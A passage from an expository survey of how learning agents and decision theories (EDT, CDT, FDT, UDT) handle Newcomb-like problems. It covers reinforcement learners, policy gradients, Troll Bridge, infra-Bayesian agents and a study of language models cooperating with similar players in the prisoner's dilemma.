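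They set the temperature at step n to n^(−k), where a larger k means faster cooling, and stopped each run after 5,000 steps. They counted a run as successful if the learner's Q-value for Aleppo was then at least 5.5. (A learner that always went to Aleppo would have a value near 5, and one that mixed correctly would have a value near 6.67.) They did 20,000 runs for every k that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 runs for every multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough. The plot of success rate against k had a kink at k = 0.5, and the extra runs confirmed that this was not sampling noise.

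A possible explanation is that the learner cools faster than its estimates improve once k exceeds 0.5. A softmax learner goes to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus when Aleppo's Q-value is higher by exactly τ ln 2. After 5,000 steps, this difference is about 0.054 if k is 0.3 and 0.0098 if k is 0.5. The random error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly as n^(−0.5), so if k is above 0.5, the required difference eventually becomes smaller than the error, and the learner may commit to one city by chance.

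In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the opponent draws its throw from the same policy as the learner, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game, and that the long-run frequencies of ε-greedy learners do not converge either. Their evidence is five runs of each kind of learner and a plot of the ε-greedy learner's expected direction of change, in which no point seems to attract the learner. In the runs with ε = 0.01, the learner kept switching its usual throw, and each cycle took longer than the last.

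Failing to converge may be better for the agent here. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to make each throw a third of the time, which earns (1 − 10)/3 = −3 a round, the worst of any policy. An agent that always makes the same throw draws every round and gets 0. The ε-greedy learner does not converge, but it is always close to such a policy, so it loses only about 0.09 a round. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows the agent's policy, the even mix is optimal, and some value-based learners find it.

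### Policy gradients

*Policy-gradient* algorithms adjust the policy's probabilities directly, in whichever direction they estimate will raise the average reward, so they don't need a table of Q-values. Bell and colleagues left these algorithms for later work, so the following example is not theirs.

In the small Newcomb problem, V(π) = 5 + 5x, where x is the probability of one-boxing, so an algorithm that followed the true slope of +5 would increase x until it always one-boxed. The slope has two parts:

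dV/dx = [q(one, π) − q(two, π)] + [x · dq(one, π)/dx + (1 − x) · dq(two, π)/dx]

The first part, the direct effect of one-boxing more often, equals 10x − (5 + 10x) = −5. The second part, the effect of the predictor's response, equals 10x + 10(1 − x) = 10.

The standard estimator estimates only the first part. It multiplies each reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with x, and averages the results. This is correct if the reward for each action does not depend on the policy. Here it yields −5 at every x between 0 and 1, so the algorithm lowers x until it two-boxes every time and earns 5. More data would not help, because the estimate of the first part is already accurate.

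The same algorithm one-boxes if the predictor knows the random seed. The payoffs of the two actions are then fixed, so the second part of the slope is zero and the estimator correctly finds +5. The estimator is also correct if the predictor has a fixed accuracy. This fits an early experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016), where unmodified learning algorithms learned to make the choice with the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

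Several groups have tried to restore the missing part. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the policy-gradient theorem for environments that shift with the policy, and builds an algorithm on it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that doesn't need a model of the response. It tries two slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and compares the total rewards. In the small Newcomb problem, one-boxing 60 per cent of the time earns 8 and one-boxing 40 per cent of the time earns 7, so the estimated slope is (8 − 7)/0.2 = 5, the correct value.

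Chen and Huang contrast this with the usual method, *repeated retraining*, which finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, and starts again once the environment has responded. Retraining is designed only to find a stable policy, which may be worse than the optimal one by a fixed amount. In Newcomb's problem, it reaches two-boxing after one round and stays there. In Death in Damascus, a retrained agent that starts in one city switches cities every round and always meets Death.

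Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, but they need strong assumptions. The environment must respond smoothly, every policy must visit every state often enough, and the objective must include a bonus for randomness that outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy. Because of the bonus, the policy that scores best may not earn the most. In practice, each trial also has to last until the environment has responded. If other drivers take months to notice that a car has become more assertive, a week's trial mostly measures how well assertive driving works for a car that others still expect to be cautious.

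### Learners that credit whole strategies

A learner can assign values to policies instead of single actions. Suppose it chooses between "always one-box" and "always two-box", keeps to its choice for a while, and records the average reward for each. One-boxing will average 10 and two-boxing 5, so it will learn to one-box. The problem and the rewards are the same as before, but the learner now credits each reward to the policy, which is what the predictor responds to.

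Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model natural selection in a population of people who are randomly matched with a population of predictors. The predictors can observe a person's type. One type takes its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utility, and one-boxes. The other type ignores its predictability and two-boxes. Selection favours the one-boxers because a type's success depends on its average payoff, which includes the type's effect on the prediction.

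Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A person's type comes before the prediction and influences it in the ordinary way. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the result as another case in which a person benefits from being a one-boxer before the prediction.

In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) argues more generally that agents come to act as EDT recommends if they follow what psychologists call the *law of effect*, which is to do in each new problem what was followed by high rewards in similar past problems. The average reward that followed an option estimates the expected reward conditional on taking it, which is the quantity that EDT maximises. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial, but the result is interesting because agents can follow this rule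 without testing what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

This is consistent with the results for value-based learners, even though Q-values are also averages of past rewards, because Bell and colleagues' learners select a policy but assign values to actions. If the policy has settled, the records for each action all come from that one policy, and two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing. EDT also two-boxes for an agent that knows its own policy, as in the tickle defence. A learner that keeps separate records for different policies does not take its policy as given, so it compares 10 for the one-boxing policy with 5 for the two-boxing policy.

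What a learner does under the law of effect also depends on which past problems it treats as similar. In XOR blackmail, the learner pays if it looks back only at days when a letter arrived, and refuses if it compares long periods under each policy. The law of effect does not specify which comparison to make.

### Language models facing similar players

An agent's environment can depend on its policy even without a predictor, if the other player reasons as the agent does. This is becoming common because many AI agents run on the same few language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten responses at each level.

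When not told how similar the other player was, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When told, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level of similarity. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, even at 100 per cent similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of its choices, but never cooperated at 100 per cent similarity.

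The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them were usually trying to get the best result for themselves, not to be generous. As the stated similarity rose, they increasingly argued that two similar players would make the same choice, which is the evidential argument for cooperating with a twin. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally instead, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence. Kundu and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

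An agent that uses a similarity score in an evidential calculation must also assume what the other player does when it does not copy the agent. In most of the models' calculations the other player then defects, though in a few it does the opposite of what the model does. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000, the first assumption favours cooperation at any similarity above 0.1 per cent, and the second only above 50.05 per cent.

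These models were not learning from the game, so the experiment is evidence of how they reason about similar players, not of what rewards would teach them. Their cooperation seems fragile. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference, and Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a later test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A model that does this can cooperate with a player whose choice is unconnected to its own, which neither EDT nor CDT would recommend.

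## Exploration the predictor can foresee, and learning whole policies

Random exploration gives an agent misleading results when the predictor cannot foresee it. One fix is to explore in a way the predictor does foresee. Another is to build agents that learn or calculate the value of whole policies. Two problems have become standard tests for such fixes.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

More computing power can make an agent poorer. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent but can still work out by abstract reasoning what the agent will do. The agent can run the predictor's calculation before it chooses, so it finds out what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes then gets it $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

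Vladimir Slepnev's *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a formal model of the problem. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic and has plenty of time. The predictor has less time but searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, and so on down to $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

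If the box is full, the agent can prove this by simulating the predictor, so it proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that two-boxing yields $1,000, so it again takes both. There is a short proof in ZFC that the agent two-boxes either way, so the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap systems. The agent no longer has time to simulate the predictor, but it can prove in ZFC that the predictor will expect one-boxing exactly when the agent one-boxes. It therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and one-boxes. In the original version, the agent can calculate the forecast but cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. That agent is arguably right to two-box, but it is worrying that it can prove that one-boxing yields nothing and cannot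 prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

The problem is interesting only if the predictor would have made a different forecast for a different sort of agent. A program that always leaves the box empty is right about every two-boxer, but that gives nobody a reason to one-box.

Ordinary exploration does not help here because, as *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out, the predictor cannot tell when the agent is exploring.

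### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, exploring itself causes the harm. An agent can stay on its side of a river for a payoff of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 1. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because it is exploring, in which case the agent gets 0.

Suppose a learner averages its past rewards for each act and explores in 2 per cent of rounds, half the time by crossing. If it habitually stays, it crosses only when exploring, so crossing averages 0 and it keeps staying. If it habitually crosses, it makes 98 safe crossings for every one that fails, so crossing averages about 0.99 and it keeps crossing. Its starting beliefs therefore determine whether it crosses. LICDT, which values an act only by what happened during exploration, values crossing at 0 and stays.

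*Musings on Exploration* argues that this test is unfair, because no method that relies on random trials should have to succeed where someone sabotages exactly those trials. Someone could design a similar troll for almost any learning method. If an agent explores by overestimating actions it has rarely tried, the troll can punish crossings that result from the overestimate, and if the agent adds a bonus for the information an action would provide, the troll can act whenever the bonus is large. A person might also never learn to cross if the troll responded to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

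The post suggests one possible exception, *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter replied that this is also random, and the author agreed that a troll could target it by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though crossing isn't its highest-ranked action.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski agrees that a troll that only punishes exploration is unfair. He regards a version for agents that reason logically as much more serious, because such agents refuse to cross whatever they believed at the start. *Troll Bridge* (2019) sets out this version and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying 0 and being blown up −10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever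 action has the highest payoff it can prove. It then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, and that I cross anyway.
2. By my code, I cross only if I have also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. I have then proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so my formal system is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.

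So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and the agent stays.

An agent that acts only on proofs understandably stays, since it cannot prove that its own system is consistent, but an agent that weighs probabilities makes the same mistake. Suppose this second agent follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses for that reason. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It then refuses to cross, even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. An exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop crossing.

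One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player judging a move should work out what follows from it, without assuming that anyone who plays it must have gone mad and will play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because playing it would look insane.

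The chicken rule is hard to give up because it blocks the misleading proofs in the five-and-ten problem. Demski's tentative solution is to let the agent's counterfactual values agree with its conditional expectations in practice without calculating one from the other. Then a hypothetical proof that crossing is bad would not stop the agent from crossing, so step 2 would fail. As of 2021, he had not worked out such a theory in detail.

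### Irreversible mistakes and vanishing exploration

Even a tiny risk of exploring into an irreversible mistake adds up over time. If the risk is one in a million per round, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for a million rounds, and under a 0.005 per cent chance for ten million. This danger does not arise in the usual setting for LIEDT and LICDT, because each day is scored separately and no act can ruin the days that follow. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration step.

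Demski hopes for a proof that an agent will eventually try everything except what it considers too risky if it explores only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. The post suggests that a young agent could defer to a human when an act might be irreversible. Later, it could learn from safer evidence, as people can learn about nuclear weapons from small tests and modelling.

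No method can avoid every trap. A commenter on the post describes an action that leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and otherwise to hell, while the alternative gives even odds of heaven or hell. The first action is the better gamble. But if an agent treats "it leads to heaven" and "it leads to hell" as two hypotheses to test, it cannot find out which is true without risking hell. The commenter concludes that designers can only hope for an agent that does as well as possible according to their own beliefs.

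Exploration could also become rarer over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, looks for an exploration rate that falls to zero but still tests the agent's beliefs often enough. A rate of 1/n on day n is too low. Over days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected total number of exploratory acts is only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so a rich trader could make its false bets only on those days and might never lose its money.

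The solution is to consider every set of days X that a fast program can pick out. Each set gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the kth day in X, the agent adds p(X)/k to its chance of exploring. The expected number of exploratory acts within X is then at least

p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)

which grows without limit, although slowly. Each set's contribution falls to zero over time, and so does the total rate. A later post, *a difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018), warns that the method may fail if the agent has to wait a long time to learn whether it explored. A trader that enforces the exploration rate could then run up unlimited debts while it waits.

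Vanishing exploration keeps the average loss from exploring small, but it does not solve the other problems. If an agent explores independently with probability 1/n on day n, the chance that it has not explored between day 2 and day n is exactly 1/n, so it will almost surely explore eventually. Rarer exploration is also no easier to foresee. Against an equally informed predictor, LIEDT still learns to two-box, and it loses the small gain it got from one-boxing at random, so its average reward falls to the value of the transparent box.

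### Letting an earlier stage decide

An agent could learn what happens when it takes an action reliably by choosing its exploratory rounds with a rule simple enough for the predictor to compute. The predictor would then foresee exploratory one-boxing and fill the box. *Predictable Exploration* (Demski, 2017) identifies two obstacles. First, if the agent can also predict when it will explore, it knows which action it is about to take, and its estimates of the other actions' values become unreliable again. Second, predictable actions can be exploited.

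His answer to the first obstacle is to have an earlier stage of the agent's reasoning make the decision. If the agent decides using the probabilities its logical inductor gives after a short run, it can explore in a way that was unpredictable at that stage, which keeps its values well defined. A predictor that runs for longer can still foresee the exploration. But an agent that stopped thinking early would be less intelligent, so the early stage should choose only how to use the results of later thinking.

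The second obstacle appears in the prisoner's dilemma. If the opponent foresees that the agent will cooperate in an exploratory round, the opponent can defect and leave the agent with nothing. If the opponent foresees that the agent will defect, it defects too, and the agent gets $1,000 in the twin version. An agent that explores single acts predictably therefore still learns to defect.

Exploring policies can work better because the opponent can respond to a rule. Demski's example is *NicerBot*, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that raises its own probability by one percentage point loses $10 but gains $10,000, because NicerBot then cooperates one point more often. An opponent that understands this will cooperate, so the agent learns that being NicerBot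 is profitable and makes it a habit. The small extra probability also moves two NicerBots towards full cooperation, whereas two agents that matched each other's probability exactly could get stuck at any level of cooperation.

Some opponents would not respond this way. LIEDT and LICDT defect against NicerBot because they treat their own probability of cooperating as already fixed. A shrewder opponent might defect on purpose until the agent tried an even more generous policy. This would train the agent, though the opponent would do somewhat worse in the meantime.

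Exploring policies also matters when the best policy is random. In Death in Damascus, a man who predictably tries each city in turn meets Death every time. He learns that both cities are worth 0, but not that choosing between them with equal probability is worth 5.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) combines these ideas. On day n, the agent first runs its inductor for a time f(n), much shorter than the full running time, and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full time and uses the policy to decide how to act on the results. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has time to reproduce the choice of policy but not the later thinking, so a policy of one-boxing regardless of the later thinking earns the million. If the predictor fills the box for anyone who one-boxes with probability above 0.95, the agent can one-box just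 over 95 per cent of the time and average almost $1,000,050.

This is a limited form of UDT. It pays in counterfactual mugging when the "coin" is a mathematical fact that the early stage cannot work out, such as whether some distant digit of π is odd. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

If the agent chooses its policy too late, it may already know the coin's result or the predictor's forecast, and will act on that knowledge. If it chooses too early, it relies on beliefs that are still close to nonsense, and it needs many more days to learn a good policy. An earlier stage could choose when to decide, but then something must determine when that stage runs. Demski wanted the agent to choose at the earliest stage at which decisions are sensible, but had no definition of "sensible" and called the method "just a dirty trick".

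The method also leaves open how the agent should use later knowledge to compare actions. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that information about whether the agent is exploring is available at the later stages, so they may again give some actions a probability of zero. According to Demski's proof sketch, policy selection also still fails Troll Bridge, because however slowly f(n) grows, the early stage eventually runs long enough to find the argument against crossing.

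### Infra-Bayesian agents

The remaining proposals give the agent a model in which the world may depend on what sort of agent it is. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, is designed for agents that cannot describe their environment completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and maximises its average payoff, but an infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities. It then picks the policy whose worst result across the hypotheses in the set is best.

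*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from 2026, describes the first working program of this kind, for problems with a single state. Each hypothesis consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a policy π is

min [λ · E(reward) + b]

where the minimum is over the hypotheses that apply if the agent follows π, and each expectation uses that hypothesis's μ. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent moves the value they would have had into b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. In each round, the program scores a list of candidate policies, picks the best, and draws an action from it.

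In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The average payoff is therefore

V = 10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + 1 − p

Raising p increases V when 20α exceeds 11, so α must exceed 0.55, the paper's threshold. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing averages 9 and always two-boxing averages 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program chose the best policy at each accuracy. The paper reports that the same approach also finds the best policies in Asymmetric Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

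However, the Newcomb result does not depend on worst-case reasoning. The program starts with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has one complete hypothesis and nothing to learn, and the worst case is the same as the ordinary average. Any agent that maximised V(π) with this model would one-box. The experiment does not test whether an infra-Bayesian agent could learn from experience that a predictor responds to its policy.

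The paper does test learning in a problem with a trap. One slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also sometimes makes the player lose 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent's rate was 4 per cent, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct expectation. But when only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it about 40 short of the best possible total, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. Worst-case reasoning is thus a partial answer to the objection about irreversible acts, for designers who are willing to accept lower rewards in exchange for safety that they may not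 need.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A standard learning agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but not which actions it will take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict both. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a "universe" that contains the agent's policy, its environment and any other agents. When the agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, so its own action can be evidence about what others will do.

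Suppose such an agent faces the prisoner's dilemma with the twin version's payoffs. It gives probability 0.3 to universes where both players cooperate because they are alike, and 0.3 to universes where both defect for the same reason. It divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the four combinations of choices in universes where the players are unrelated. The probability that the other player cooperates is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 given that the agent cooperates, and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 given that it defects. The agent therefore expects $800,000 from cooperating and $201,000 from defecting. This is EDT's calculation, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that treated its own choice as independent of the other player's would give the other player a 0.5 chance of cooperating either way, and would defect to gain an extra $1,000.

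Meulemans and colleagues argue that the assumption that agents are similar is not arbitrary. A *Solomonoff prior* gives more probability to universes that a shorter program can describe. One program used twice has a shorter description than two unrelated programs, so universes with similar agents get extra weight. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

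The main result is that if several such agents interact repeatedly, and each gives positive probability to the true universe (a *grain of truth*), their predictions become accurate. Their behaviour then approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is close to a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. Under a similar condition, ordinary Bayesian agents approach a Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma played once means mutual defection.

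The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because each agent's hypotheses must include the other agent's policy, which itself depends on the other agent's hypotheses. Adding a missing policy to one agent's hypotheses changes what that agent does, so the other agent's hypotheses may become incomplete. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a prediction method, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same method. The resulting agents are theoretical ideals that consider every computable universe, but Meulemans and colleagues suggest that language models resemble them in one respect, since a model trained on sequences of actions and observations predicts both.

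The word "subjective" matters because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong. An agent that always defects, for example, may never learn that cooperating would leave it better off. An agent can also learn its own policy so well that its choice is no longer much evidence about anyone else, as in the tickle defence. The theory therefore allows similar agents to cooperate, but the convergence result does not guarantee that they will.

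### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an untaken action would have paid. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and observes only the rewards of the options it takes. For each decision, it makes a choice and estimates the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is *boundedly rational* in their sense if it meets two conditions:

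- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the total shortfall between rewards and promises in those tests must grow without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money until they can no longer win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that grows without limit in total, so the agent never rejects a hypothesis forever without further tests. The combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average.

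Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the theory with an offer that no agent with perfect logical knowledge can handle consistently. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and otherwise 0. If a deterministic agent knew which option it would take, the other would be worth more. A boundedly rational agent settles on the first. Following the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" always yields the predicted 0.5, so the agent can estimate its reward at less than 0.5 only finitely many times. After that, its estimates are at least 0.5, and it must earn that much on average to justify them. Since the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent must almost always take the first.

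The same argument leads to one-boxing against a predictor that foresees every choice. Whenever the agent tests "one-box and expect a million", it receives the million, while two-boxing never pays more than $1,000. Another theorem extends the guarantee to options whose payoffs vary unpredictably around a known average, which covers a predictor that makes occasional random errors.

The main advantage over ordinary exploration is that the tests need not be random, so a predictor that can run the agent's code can foresee them. But if the predictor knows only the agent's habit, a habitual two-boxer that tests one-boxing finds an empty box and gets less than the hypothesis promised. The theorem then guarantees only the $1,000 in the transparent box. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more than the agent's own estimate, which would be dangerous if such a hypothesis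 recommended an irreversible action. The theory does not address this danger because it considers only the reward for the current decision.

Many theories of learning instead require low *regret*, which is the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned from other options. In the offer above, a deterministic agent has a regret of 0.5 whichever option it takes. Randomising can reduce its regret if the environment cannot predict the draw. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement of rationality, because reducing regret can mean earning less. In Newcomb's problem, with the contents of the boxes held fixed, a one-boxer always has a regret of $1,000 and a two-boxer has none, even though one-boxers earn more when the predictor is reliable.

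Two of these agents playing a game against each other can reach a wide range of results. In the long run, each must earn at least its *maximin* payoff, which is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action whatever the other player does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this is $1,000, from defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of boundedly rational agents settles arbitrarily close to it. Two agents can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time, although each cares only about the current round, but another pair that meets the same conditions can end up almost always defecting.

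## The verdicts compared across theories

The table gives the verdicts of four decision theories on seven problems. Each cell starts with the theory's usual verdict. If that verdict depends on an assumption that descriptions of the problem often leave open, the cell also gives the assumption, in italics, and the verdict that follows from it.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
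| Newcomb's problem | One-box (*self-knowledge*: two-box) | Two-box (*simulation*: one-box) | One-box (*crude predictor*: two-box) | One-box (*crude predictor*: two-box) |
| Transparent Newcomb, on seeing a full box | Two-box (*simulation*: one-box) | Two-box (*simulation*: one-box) | One-box (*crude predictor*: two-box) | One-box (*crude predictor*: two-box) |
| Death in Damascus, where fleeing costs $1 | Stay (*coin*: mix) | No stable choice (*coin*: a mix is stable) | Stay (*coin*: mix) | Stay (*coin*: mix) |
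| Smoking lesion | Abstain (*self-knowledge*: smoke) | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke (*evidential reading*: abstain) |
| XOR blackmail, on receiving the letter | Pay (*self-knowledge*: refuse) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuse (*simulation*: pay) | Refuse (*simulation*: pay) | Pay (*crude predictor*: refuse) | Pay (*crude predictor*: refuse) |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse (*simulation*: pay) | Refuse (*simulation*: pay) | Pay (*prior*: refuse) | Pay (*prior*: refuse) |

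- *Self-knowledge*: the agent already knows the urge or inclination that links its action to the prediction or the lesion, so the action is no further evidence.
- *Simulation*: the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent with the same observations. The agent cannot tell whether it is the copy, and it cares about the real agent's payoff either way.
- *Crude predictor*: the forecast does not depend on the agent's algorithm, as when a predictor goes by nationality.
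- *Coin*: the agent can randomise in a way that Death cannot foresee.
- *Evidential reading*: UDT counts correlations between a policy and the lesion, even though the policy does not affect the lesion.
- *Prior*: before the toss, the agent thought it fairly likely that it would meet a predictor who rewards refusal.

FDT and UDT have the same usual verdict in every row. FDT's verdict matches EDT's but not CDT's on Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, and matches CDT's but not EDT's on the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail. It differs from both in the other three rows.

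CDT supports two-boxing less firmly than its reputation suggests. Neal, who defends CDT, accepts both verdicts in its first cell. He also finds that if the predictor runs several simulations because each is somewhat unreliable, the agent may do best to choose at random.

### Which node each theory changes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains this pattern by adding a second node for each variable in the usual causal graph. In the resulting *mechanised causal graph*, the second node is the variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's action is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the action and another from the policy to the mechanism of the prediction, since the predictor bases its forecast on how the agent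 chooses. If the agent can see into the boxes, an arrow also runs from the prediction to the action.

Let o be what the agent has observed. The theories then score an action a or a policy π as follows:

EDT score of a = E[U | a, o]

CDT score of a = E[U | do(a), o]

FDT score of π = E[U | do(π)]

EDT conditions on the action, CDT intervenes on the action, and FDT intervenes on the policy. Unlike the other two, FDT does not condition on the observation o. This matters in transparent Newcomb because o reveals the prediction.

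On this account, FDT departs from CDT in two ways: it chooses a policy without updating on observations, and it uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the first change is enough to make CDT one-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to the policy itself. But an updateless CDT would still defect against a twin with the same source code, because a physical intervention on the agent's policy changes only the agent's own copy of the program. A logical intervention changes what the shared code does wherever it runs.

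A theory can be evidential, causal or functional, and it can update or not, which makes six theories. MacDermott and colleagues had not seen one of these, updateful FDT, in earlier work. An agent that follows it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin, but takes both boxes if it can see the million. Updateless EDT gives the same answers as ordinary FDT in all three problems.

EDT and CDT agree in three rows where FDT differs, because both have the agent update on what it observes. Evaluating whole policies is not enough to change their verdicts, since an agent that compares policies but still conditions on seeing the full box will nearly always act as it did before.

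The claim that updateless CDT one-boxes relies on a graph with a single policy node that comes before the prediction, so intervening on the node changes the prediction. A causalist can object that an agent that starts deliberating after the predictor has examined it can only change its policy from then on. The CDT agent faces the same difficulty in retro blackmail.

The theories also need different evidence. An EDT agent can watch similar agents face the problem and record what they did and what they earned. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which someone outside the problem assigns the actions so that the predictor cannot foresee them. LICDT's random draws do not meet this condition in XOR blackmail. FDT still has no comparable method for logical interventions.

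MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. As far as they can tell, the two disagree only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. The proposal is attractive to someone who doubts that logical counterfactuals exist. However, if an agent is certain of its own policy, the difficulty about actions that are never taken also arises for policies that are never adopted.

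### Scoring a theory by what would happen if everyone followed it

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining a measure of performance. He proposes scoring a decision theory d by the average payoff people in a population would receive if an official got them all to follow d, perhaps through education. This score is written E(U(d)).

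To calculate the score, Sjölander writes an equation for each variable that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and an independent random term. An agent is a particular set of values for all the random terms. The model has one variable for the theory an agent follows and another for the agent's beliefs, so it keeps what the agent expects separate from what is true of the population. He says earlier work, including that of MacDermott and colleagues, did not make this distinction formally.

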